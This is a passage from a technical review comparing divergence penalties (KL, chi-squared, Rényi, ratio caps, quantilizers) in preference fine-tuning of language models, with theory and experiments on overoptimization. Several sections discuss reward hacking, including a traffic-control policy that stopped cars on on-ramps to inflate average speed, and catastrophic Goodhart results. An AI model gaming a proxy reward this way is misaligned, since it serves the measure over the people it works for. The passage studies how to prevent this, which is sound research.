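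To see why in a smaller example, suppose the data contain only responses A and B, which people like equally. In one possible world, an unseen response C always beats B but loses to A two thirds of the time. In the other, C always beats A but loses to B two thirds of the time. The winner is A in the first world and B in the second, and the data cover both responses well but don't show which world is real. The safest hedge, which gives A and B a quarter of the probability each and C half, still loses to some rival 58 percent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, a tie between A and B would mean that they have equal rewards, so it wouldn't matter which one the model chose.

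For general preferences, Huang and colleagues offer an iterative version in which the model competes with itself. It works under the stronger condition that, for every policy, the data cover a rival policy that does almost as well against it as the best rival does.

### Counting the penalty as part of the goal

All the losses so far are losses of true reward. Much of the later theory instead includes the penalty in the objective and measures how far a model falls short of the best attainable value of reward minus κ times the divergence, which leads to a different conclusion about KL.

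*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures performance by the penalized objective when learning from a fixed dataset. This objective is flat near the optimum, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of that error. Getting within a gap g of the optimum then requires a number of samples proportional to 1/g instead of 1/g². The paper proves that with KL, the data need to cover only the optimal policy to achieve this fast rate, but the amount of data required must grow in proportion to that policy's largest likelihood ratio. It also proves that chi-squared achieves the fast rate without any coverage condition.

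The convex conjugate explains the difference. To second order, the penalized loss is

(1/(2κ)) Σ q(a) (f∗)″(s) (e(a) − ē)²,

where s is the rescaled payoff (u − λ)/κ and ē is the average error under the weights q(f∗)″. Under KL, (f∗)″ is exp(s), the likelihood ratio, so errors count in proportion to their probability under the tuned model. Under chi-squared, (f∗)″ is 1 for every response that survives, so errors count in proportion to their probability under the reference, where the data are. Zhao and colleagues' proof bounds the chi-squared loss by ε²/κ.

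Simulations by Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this. They also ran a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with two reference policies, one uniform over the actions and one with half its probability on a single action. The choice of reference made a considerable difference under KL until the sample was large, but under chi-squared the difference vanished at a much smaller sample size.

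This guarantee has no coverage condition, but it is consistent with the theorem of Huang and colleagues, in which C* is essential. To compare the policy with p* in true reward, we must also account for the divergence of p*, which adds κ(C* − 1)/2 to the bound. Choosing κ to minimize the total, ε²/κ + κ(C* − 1)/2, gives ε√(2(C* − 1)), so the coverage coefficient returns in almost the same form as before.

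The two conclusions about KL are also compatible. Zhao and colleagues hold κ fixed, so their target is the KL optimum, however much true reward it gives up. To approach the best true reward, a developer must lower κ as the data grow, and the largest ratio at the KL optimum can then rise as exp(R/κ). Zhao and colleagues' result also doesn't show that ordinary DPO works well, because their KL method is more cautious. It subtracts a margin from each estimated reward before applying the softmax formula, and the margin is larger for responses about which the data are less informative.

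Wu and colleagues also include the penalty in the loss, but they study online learning, in which the model keeps collecting comparisons of new responses. They prove that the total loss over T rounds grows only as log T for KL, the mixed penalty and many other divergences, though not for pure chi-squared. Their second algorithm has a loss of order 1/T after T rounds.

Their bound for the first algorithm contains the largest value of 1/(t f″(t)) over all responses and candidate rewards. This value is 1 for KL and the largest likelihood ratio for KL in the opposite direction. For the mixed penalty, the expression is 1/(1 + t), which is below 1 but rises to 0.99 for a response that tuning has almost eliminated (t = 0.01), so the proven advantage over KL can be tiny. In their simulations with ten actions, the mixed penalty had smaller losses than KL. But each loss includes its own penalty, and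 at equal κ their mixed penalty resists small changes three times as strongly as KL, so the smaller losses don't show that it produces better responses.

### Private and corrupted labels

Zhou and colleagues again consider true reward without the penalty, and ask whether the coverage theorem still holds when some preference labels are wrong. In one case, the system flips each label with a known probability ν before the developer sees it, to protect the people who give the judgments. In the other, a share α of the labels comes from an arbitrary, possibly hostile source.

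Their squared-loss version of chi-squared preference optimization keeps the dependence on √C*. Apart from the factors for reward range and coverage, the bound is

√(L/n)/(1 − 2ν) + √α.

Flipping a quarter of the labels doubles the first term, so it takes four times as much data to compensate. The second term, √α, doesn't shrink with more data. If 1 percent of the labels are corrupt, it is 0.1. Zhou and colleagues believe a better analysis could replace √α with α.

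The order of random flipping and corruption matters. Flipping weakens the signal in the labels, and the learner scales it up by 1/(1 − 2ν) to compensate. If the corruption comes after the flipping, this scaling also magnifies the corrupt labels, and the second term becomes √(α/(1 − 2ν)). With a quarter of the labels flipped and 1 percent corrupt, the term rises from 0.1 to 0.14.

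## Which divergences hold up against heavy-tailed reward errors

The coverage theorem applies to errors that shrink as the developer collects more comparisons, but some errors don't shrink. If the people who compare responses like flattery, more comparisons will only train the reward model to score flattery highly. Such errors can also be enormous for a few responses. Whether a divergence can limit their effect depends on how often the reference model produces those responses.

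### A bound from the convex conjugate

Let e(a) be the amount by which the reward overrates response a. By the definition of the conjugate f∗, st can never exceed f(t) + f∗(s). Setting s = e(a) and t = p(a)/q(a) and averaging over q gives

Σ p(a) e(a) ≤ D_f(p‖q) + Σ q(a) f∗(e(a)).

The left side is the tuned model's average error. The first term on the right measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and the second depends only on the reference. If the second term is finite, limiting the divergence limits the error.

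The price κ enters if we divide the errors by κ first. Rearranged, the inequality becomes

average true reward ≥ [ average reward − κ D_f(p‖q) ] − κ Σ q(a) f∗(e(a)/κ).

The developer maximizes the bracket, and the last term doesn't depend on the tuned model, so tuning raises a lower bound on true reward as long as the last term is finite. For chi-squared, that term is at most the reference's average error plus Σ q e²/(2κ), which has the same form as the overoptimization term in the coverage argument.

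### What each penalty requires

Ohnishi and Honorio (2020) work out the inequality for many divergences in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*. The next table shows how fast f∗ grows for each one, and therefore which property of the error must be finite under the reference. A moment of order m is the average of \|e\|^m.

| Penalty | f∗(s) for large s | What must be finite |
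|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon, squared Hellinger, total variation, KL in the opposite direction | Infinite beyond a fixed s | The largest error |
| KL penalty | exp(s) − 1 | The average of exp(ce) for some c > 0 |
| Power family, α > 1 | Grows as s^(α/(α−1)) | The moment of order α/(α − 1) |
| Chi-squared and mixed chi-squared | Grows as s²/2 | The variance |
| Cap on the ratio, p/q ≤ B | Bs | The mean |

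For the power family, Hölder's inequality gives the same condition in a form that multiplies the two parts. With m = α/(α − 1),

Σ p\|e\| ≤ (Σ q t^α)^(1/α) · (Σ q\|e\|^m)^(1/m).

At α = 2, this is the Cauchy–Schwarz step from the coverage argument. The exponent of 1.25 that Huang and colleagues used in most of their comparisons requires a finite fifth moment, a much stronger condition than finite variance. Under a sharper version of the bound for chi-squared, tuning can raise the average error by at most σ√(2D), where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference and D is the chi-squared divergence.

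An error e is heavy-tailed if the average of exp(ce) is infinite for every positive c. For some heavy tails, only KL and the divergences above it in the table fail. For example, if the chance of an error above x falls as exp(−√x), every power moment is finite, so every power penalty with α above 1 still works. If the chance falls as a power of x, some of these power penalties fail too.

Statisticians make the same substitution when they bound the loss of a predictor chosen at random after seeing the data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives a bound that uses chi-squared in place of KL and requires only that losses have finite variance. The bound is much weaker at high confidence, because cutting the chance of failure from 5 percent to 0.05 percent makes the margin ten times as wide.

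### A Pareto example

Suppose errors in the reference model's responses follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent k, so the chance of an error above x is x^(−k) for x ≥ 1. With k = 3, the average error is 1.5. Now suppose tuning raises the total probability of responses with errors above x from x^(−3) to ε = 1/√x, and lowers the probabilities of all other responses proportionally so that the total remains 1.

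| x | ε | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 5,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 5 × 10⁷ | 151 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.034 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1,501 |

Going down the table, the KL divergence approaches zero while the average error grows without limit. The KL divergence is roughly ε times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and that logarithm grows much more slowly than ε shrinks. The contribution to the average error is 1.5εx, which keeps rising.

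Limiting the chi-squared divergence rules these models out. With a limit of ½, tuning can raise the probability of errors above x to only about x^(−1.5), which adds no more than 1.5/√x to the average error. No change within this limit can raise the average error by more than one standard deviation (0.87), so the average can't exceed 2.37.

With k = 1.5, the variance is infinite and chi-squared fails too. The same budget allows a probability of x^(−0.75) for errors above x, and those errors average 3x. These errors add 30 to the average error at x = 10,000 and 300 at x = 100 million. A power penalty would need an exponent above 3 to keep this contribution bounded. In general, the exponent must exceed k/(k − 1), which goes to infinity as k falls to 1. At k = 1, even the untuned reference model has an infinite average error.

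### Ratio caps and quantilizers

A cap on p/q holds up against the heaviest tails. If fine-tuning can't make any response more than B times as likely as it was under the reference model, the fine-tuned model's average reward error is at most B times the reference model's average overestimate, counting underestimates as zero.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decision rule with this property, the quantilizer, as a safer alternative to maximization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer with B = 10 ranks actions by reward and samples from the top tenth of the reference distribution. It has the highest average reward of any policy with p/q ≤ 10, because it gives the best actions the maximum ratio until the probabilities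 sum to 1.

Suppose the measured rewards of the reference's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are 0.1 too high on average. Sampling from the top 45 percent guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.55, compared with 0.4 from copying the reference. Sampling from the top 5 percent gives no useful guarantee, because the average error could be as high as 2. *When to use quantilization* reaches a similar conclusion, that quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions are much better than imitation, and that imitation is usually best otherwise.

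Choosing the best of n sampled responses also caps the ratio at n. A response can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times its reference probability.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergences, which connect these cases, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite under tails that decay like exp(−x^θ). For best-of-n sampling, the reward grows roughly as (log n)^(1/θ), so at θ = ½, going from 10 samples to 100 quadruples this term.

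A Rényi penalty with a fixed weight κ is much weaker than a Rényi budget, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. In the Pareto example with k = 3, giving half the probability to responses with errors above x adds 0.75x to the average error. The coverage coefficient rises to about x³/4, so the penalty grows as 3κ log x. For any κ, the extra reward exceeds the penalty once x is large enough.

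Zhang and colleagues also ran two stress tests on language models, one that artificially stretched the tail of the reward and one that attacked the reward model with unusual token sequences. Higher-order Rényi penalties restrained extreme rewards better than KL did and kept the reward closer to a more reliable "gold" reward. These tests support using such penalties against heavy-tailed errors, but they don't show how often ordinary reward models have those errors.

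### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove an extreme version for KL. If the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference, then for every target reward and every KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has a mean reward above the target. Their proof uses a construction like the one in the Pareto example. They extend it to language models by showing that a model writing token by token can reproduce the required distribution over whole responses.

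Kwa and colleagues combine this with a second result. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the untuned model is close to zero can't be much better than that model. So a policy can get arbitrarily high reward without being much better than the untuned model. Neither result assumes that errors are independent of quality.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed weight on the KL penalty, reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, and true quality might grow too. They worry more about developers who adjust the weight to hold KL divergence at a target. Once the reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other responses good.

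If reward error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the optimal policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the weight on the penalty falls to zero.

Conditioning on a high reward leads to the same division. A quantilizer does this, with B equal to one over the chance of passing the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises. A cap therefore prevents disaster at a moderate B, but any improvement in average quality disappears as B keeps rising.

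### The tails of real reward models

A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so its reward errors have a maximum. In practice, heavy tails matter if the error distribution looks heavy-tailed over the range that tuning can reach.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's rewards for the Llama texts and Pythia's rewards for random tokens were both close to normally distributed. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution has.

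Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The highest reward they found was only 2.24, for a sequence Llama would almost never write. A model that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. A stronger search might find worse cases, but these results show no sign of catastrophic Goodhart.

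Light-tailed errors that are independent of response quality should not cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues saw it clearly. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors do depend on quality, because the features that fool a reward model also make responses worse. They also can't rule out that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails than the open ones.

A small example of theirs shows that dependence can do damage even when errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality. Let quality follow a standard normal distribution. Let the error have variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and be exactly zero otherwise. Almost every response with a very high reward then comes from the middle range, so selecting for reward never yields outstanding quality. (Kwa and colleagues state that average quality tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because responses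 at the top of the range need less error to reach the threshold, but it still doesn't grow without limit.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and trace the difference to the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when error and quality are dependent, a lighter tail can go with worse responses, reversing the usual ranking. In its example, the error has a Pareto tail and is largest where quality is low. With tail exponent k, responses with an error of x have an average quality of 2x^(−k), compared with 1 overall. At x = 10, that is 0.06 for k = 1.5 but only 0.002 for k = 3. The moment conditions in the table still hold because they limit the average error whatever it depends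 on.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume nothing about tails beyond finite variance. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys when cars drive as people do. A policy trained to maximize average speed stopped its cars on the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely.

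Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that uses visit frequencies, meaning the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. Let D be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit frequencies. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the reference, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. Then

true gain ≥ ( g − √(2(1 − r²)D) ) / r,

with the true gain measured in standard deviations of the true reward. (They omit the factor of one half from chi-squared, so their formula has no 2.) The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts r times the true one from the proxy. Under the reference, what remains has mean zero and variance 1 − r². The chi-squared inequality above then limits how far its average can rise under the new policy.

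If a reward model's mean squared error is 20 percent of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.8. With D = ½, any proxy gain above 0.6 then guarantees a true improvement, and a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.375. The bound applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference visits. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which the bound is never positive, even though some policy would improve both rewards.

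#### Actions or visits

Most fine-tuning penalizes changes in the choice of action, averaged over the states visited. In tasks with many steps, this penalty can be small even when outcomes change a lot. Suppose that at each step the reference has a 1 percent chance of permanently leaving a good state, and a new policy doubles that chance. The KL divergence between their choices is only 0.004 per step. But in Laidlaw and colleagues' example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the time spent in the two states falls from a half to a third. They prove that no f-divergence between action choices, however it is scaled, is guaranteed to prevent reward hacking in every environment.

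They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. The table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs at its best penalty weight. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
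| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In insulin dosing, applying the penalty to visits instead of actions made a large difference, while switching from KL to chi-squared made a small one. Chi-squared won by a wide margin only in the tomato gridworld. When Laidlaw and colleagues counted visits to states alone, KL did better in the pandemic simulator, scoring −10.24 compared with −10.68 for chi-squared.

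For a language model that answers one prompt at a time, penalties on actions and on visits are the same, so only the choice of divergence can matter. Chi-squared was ahead by 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the lead is weak evidence. In the experiments as a whole, chi-squared worked over a wider range of penalty weights, which is useful because a developer who can't observe the true reward can't pick the best weight as the researchers did.

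#### The worst reward with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy:

worst-case true gain = r g − √(1 − r²) · √(2D − g²).

In the example with r = 0.8, D = ½ and g = 0.9, this guarantees 0.46 instead of 0.375. Both formulas become positive once g exceeds √(2(1 − r²)D), so they guarantee improvement for the same policies. The policy with the highest guarantee can still differ between the two formulas.

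Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original method still visited some states and actions the reference never visits. The penalty for this is infinite in theory, but it depends on a ratio of visit frequencies that a neural network has to estimate, and the original training updated that network too little. Training it more thoroughly reduced the problem and improved worst-case results, even without the new formula.

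Their method maximizes worst-case reward, so it unsurprisingly scored best on that measure. A more informative test sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, their method had a higher average reward and lower variance than the original over a wide range of correlations.

### Penalties as protection against an adversary

Liu and colleagues start with a set of possible rewards and derive a penalty. One can also start with a penalty and ask which reward changes it guards against. For each policy, the conjugate inequality becomes an equality at the worst pattern of errors, so

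average reward − κ D_f(p‖q) = min over Δ of [ Σ p(a)(r(a) − Δ(a)) + κ Σ q(a) f∗(Δ(a)/κ) ].

An imaginary adversary lowers the reward of each response by Δ(a), but doing so adds the second sum to the developer's objective. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves that optimizing against this adversary is equivalent to optimizing with a penalty, for a general class of penalties. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) uses this equivalence to describe the reward changes that a given policy is robust to.

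For a response with a reference probability of one in a million and κ = 1, the adversary's penalty for lowering the reward by 10 is 0.022 under KL and 0.00006 under chi-squared. Because the penalty for attacking rare responses is much smaller under chi-squared, a policy that must withstand those attacks relies less on rare responses. Under Jensen–Shannon, the adversary's penalty is infinite for any reduction above 0.35, so the policy has no protection against larger errors.

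The adversary's best choice against the optimal policy is Δ = κf′(p/q). This lowers the reward of every response with positive probability to the multiplier λ, so the developer gains nothing by shifting probability among those responses. In this worst case, the more tuning has promoted a response, the more the reward overrates it. Real errors need not follow that pattern, and the equivalence doesn't show that they fall within the adversary's set.

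### Errors that are common under the reference

No divergence corrects a reward that misranks responses the reference model often produces. In the earlier three-response example, misranking the two common responses made tuning harmful under both KL and chi-squared, and a cap on the ratio has the same weakness. A larger penalty weight or a tighter cap reduces the damage, but at best it leaves the model unchanged. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes a positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards, and here the correlation is negative.

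*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the policy's movement but leaves the faulty reward unchanged. The paper adds that some developers now train large reasoning models without a KL penalty. Its two examples are training with rule-based rewards, where a program checks the answer, and training with long chains of reasoning, where moving far from the initial model can be useful.

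Developers can also clip the reward to a fixed range, which removes the heavy tail, so a KL penalty is enough to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping introduces its own error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both fell below the range.

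## What changes in language models when the divergence changes

Researchers usually compare two penalties by training a model with each and scoring the results. Which penalty scores better can depend on what they hold equal: the weight κ, the resistance to small changes κf″(1), the distance the models move from the reference, or the average reward at which training stops.

### What makes a comparison fair

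The earlier three-response example shows the problem. The next table compares a KL penalty of weight 0.1 with the mixed chi-squared penalty, matched in each of the four ways. In the third column, the reward overrates only the rare, worst response. In the last column, it also misranks the two common responses.

| What both penalties share | Weight of the mixed penalty | True quality: rare response overrated | True quality: common responses also misranked |
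|---|---|---|---|
| (KL penalty, for comparison) | | 0.818 | 0.621 |
| Weight κ | 0.1 | 0.799 | 0.673 |
| Resistance to small changes | 0.05 | 0.838 | 0.618 |
| KL distance from the reference | 0.0533 | 0.835 | 0.623 |
| Average reward | 0.0526 | 0.836 | 0.622 |

At equal weights, the mixed penalty looks worse than KL in the first case, where only the rare response is overrated, and better in the second, where the common responses are misranked. This is because the mixed penalty resists small changes twice as strongly, so the model moves less, which hurts when the reward is mostly right and helps when it is mostly wrong. Under any of the other three matches, the mixed penalty is about 0.02 better in the first case, and the two penalties are practically tied in the second.

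Comparing policies at equal distance can also mislead, because the result depends partly on which distance is used. By construction, the KL-penalized policy has the highest average reward of any policy at the same KL distance, and the chi-squared-penalized policy has the highest at its chi-squared distance. In the first case, the KL policy has an average reward of 0.525. A chi-squared policy at the same KL distance gets 0.524, but one at the same chi-squared distance gets 0.530. A plot of measured reward against KL therefore favours the KL penalty. Plotting true quality against either distance or measured reward, over a range of penalty weights, is more informative.

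In real training, the methods being compared differ in further ways. One may have had more settings to choose from, or may look better only because the other was trained for too long.

### Summarization with a small model

The main test of chi-squared preference optimization is a summarization experiment by Huang and colleagues. They started from Pythia-1b, an open one-billion-parameter model that had already learned to summarize from examples. They trained it further with either DPO or their own method on about 93,000 pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline, so a win rate of 50 percent means the two are equally good. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three random seeds.

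| Weight κ | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method (percent) | DPO (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The two methods' best win rates, 56.5 and 55.8 percent, differ by much less than the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues also searched over four versions of their link function at each weight. If the four versions were equally good, picking the one with the highest win rate would add about 1.5 points by luck. So the experiment gives no evidence that the chi-squared method can produce a better model than well-tuned DPO.

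The results show that the chi-squared method is much less sensitive to bad settings than DPO. After four passes at κ = 0.05, it leads DPO by 10 points, more than five standard errors. In a two-pass run, DPO's win rate peaked about halfway through the first pass and then fell, while the chi-squared method's kept rising before levelling off. Huang and colleagues describe their method as robust over two orders of magnitude of κ, although the values of κ in the table differ only by a factor of ten.

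Each row compares the methods at equal weights, which is not a fair match because the same κ requires different likelihood ratios. At κ = 0.05, raising a response's implicit reward by 1 takes a ratio of e^20 under DPO, but only about e^10 to e^12 under the milder link function that Huang and colleagues used in most runs. Lowering κ to 0.005 for the milder link brings its ratio to about e^21, close to DPO's at 0.05. With this adjustment, DPO is ahead after one pass, 55.8 to 50.6 percent, slightly behind after two, 50.3 to 52.8, and far behind after four, 38.0 to 51.6.

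This stability likely comes from how the two methods respond when a model sees the same pairs repeatedly. Each pass pushes the predicted preference for the chosen summary closer to certainty, and reaching 99.3 percent takes an implicit reward difference of 5. If the chosen summary supplies all of that difference, the required ratio is e^100 under DPO at κ = 0.05, but only about e^28 under the milder link function at 0.005. A stronger penalty on small changes can't explain the stability, because the chi-squared method at κ = 0.005 resists small changes at most a fifth as strongly as DPO does at 0.05.

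At the same κ, the chi-squared method also kept the model much closer to the reference in KL, which confirms that it penalizes movement more. A DPO run with a higher κ would also stay closer, but the experiment didn't test any κ above 0.05, so it can't show whether such a run would have been just as stable.

Huang and colleagues call these evaluations preliminary. The experiment shows that changing the link function can prevent a collapse without changing the data or the model. It doesn't show how large the benefit is for bigger models, which may start with better coverage of good responses, or for long responses, where likelihood ratios become extreme. The five contributions that Zhou and colleagues list for their follow-up work are all theoretical.

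### Variety in answers to checkable problems

Another reason for interest in other divergences is the concern that fine-tuned models give less varied responses. Wang and colleagues extended DPO to other divergences in 2023 and presented this as a way to balance quality against diversity. Wu and colleagues describe that line of work as largely empirical. More recent experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and database queries.

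Training of this kind often makes a model more accurate on its first attempt but less likely to find a correct answer at least once in many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute the decline to the KL penalty, which they call "mode-seeking" because it lets a model settle on one kind of solution. They recommend KL in the opposite direction, D_KL(q‖p), or Jensen–Shannon. Both penalize a model for abandoning solutions that the reference would produce.

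The exact optimum doesn't support this explanation. Under any f-divergence, responses with equal rewards get the same likelihood ratio to the reference. If correct answers have reward 1 and wrong ones 0, the probability of every correct solution to a problem rises by the same factor. The KL optimum therefore keeps the reference's mix of correct solutions and succeeds at least as often as the reference on every problem. A fall in pass@k must come from training that misses this optimum, for example because it uses few samples or because learning one problem changes the model's behaviour on others.

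The direction of KL can matter during training, however. Suppose a correct solution has become 100 times less likely than under the reference model. With equal penalty weights, the gradient of D_KL(q‖p) pulls its probability back up about 22 times as strongly as the gradient of D_KL(p‖q). In practice the difference can be larger, because developers estimate the usual penalty, D_KL(p‖q), from the model's current responses, where the solution seldom appears. D_KL(q‖p), by contrast, can be estimated from responses stored before training. Minimizing it then amounts to ordinary training on those responses, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsal.

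#### The database experiment

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for the Bird problem set. They first had the model attempt each problem eight times. The 2,248 problems it solved at least six times went into a "near-perfect" set, and the other 6,710 went into an "exploration" set. Their own methods apply the divergence penalty only on the near-perfect set, using stored correct responses, and train on the exploration set without a penalty.

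They compared these methods with GRPO and its later variant DAPO, neither of which has a divergence penalty. They also tested DAPO's settings with an ordinary KL penalty on all problems. The next table gives percent accuracy on Bird, on a second database test, Spider, and on six sets of mathematics problems that none of these runs trained on.

| Method | Bird, single attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
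|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| KL in the opposite direction, 0.01 | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, 0.2 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The two directions of KL perform almost identically on Bird, but on the other tests KL in the opposite direction preserves much more of what the model could already do. No method in the table keeps pass@16 at its original level on either database test.

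The comparison between the two directions of KL isn't clean, because they apply to different problems and use different samples. Li and colleagues also tested three members of the power family that lie between them. These runs used the near-perfect set, stored responses and a weight of 0.01, just like the run with KL in the opposite direction. All four divergences also have f″(1) = 1, so they are matched in both weight and resistance to small changes:

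| Exponent in the power family | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (closest to the usual KL) | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| 0.5 (squared Hellinger, rescaled) | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| 0.2 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| 0 (KL in the opposite direction) | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Pass@16 rises steadily on both database tests as the penalty for abandoning solutions gets steeper, which is the best evidence in the study that the divergence itself matters. On mathematics, however, most of the gap from the earlier table is already gone at exponent 0.8, where the average is 57.9, compared with 48.5 for the usual KL penalty on all problems and 61.0 for KL in the opposite direction. About three quarters of the improvement may therefore come from the choice of problems and the stored responses. A run of the usual KL penalty on the near-perfect set would settle whether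 it does.

Jensen–Shannon can do worse or better than both directions of KL, depending on how its weight is matched to theirs. At a weight of 0.01, its pass@16 on Bird is 68.1, which is below both. At 0.05, where it resists small changes about as strongly as the KL penalties do, its pass@16 is 70.9, and at 0.2 it is 72.4.

The choice of which problems to penalize has an even larger effect. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every problem, pass@16 rose to 76.6 on Bird, above the original model's 75.0, and to 90.3 on Spider. But single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4, lower than with no penalty. When they applied the penalty only to the 692 problems the model had solved in all eight attempts, single-attempt accuracy was 61.4 and pass@16 was 73.5.

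The results for each method come from whichever of three training runs had the highest pass@16 on Bird, so the Bird scores are probably somewhat too high for every method. The Spider and mathematics results are less prone to this bias.

#### Mathematics and larger models

When models were trained on math problems, the results depended strongly on the base model. Llama's average accuracy per attempt over seven tests hardly improved, rising from 20.0 to at most 22.1 percent. Its average pass@k fell under every method, from 55.1 to 54.4 with KL in the opposite direction and to 49.6 with the usual KL penalty.

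Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, improved in both accuracy per attempt and average pass@k under every method. Its accuracy rose from 22.3 to about 41 percent, and its pass@k rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with the usual KL penalty and to 70.4 with KL in the opposite direction. That 2.4-point gap is weak evidence because it comes entirely from two competition tests of 30 problems each, on which the model trained with the opposite direction solved five more problems in total. The differences on the other five tests cancel out.

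Li and colleagues also trained OmniSQL-32B, a larger model specialized in database queries. Pass@16 on Bird went from 79.8 before training to 79.2 with DAPO, 80.8 with KL in the opposite direction and 81.9 with Jensen–Shannon. On Spider, the same three methods scored 91.7, 93.3 and 93.1, compared with 93.6 before training. The penalties still helped, but there was less loss to prevent. Li and colleagues did not report a run with the usual KL penalty at this size, so the experiment shows that a penalty on stored responses helps, but not that one divergence is better than another.

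#### Why weak protection against rare responses does little harm here

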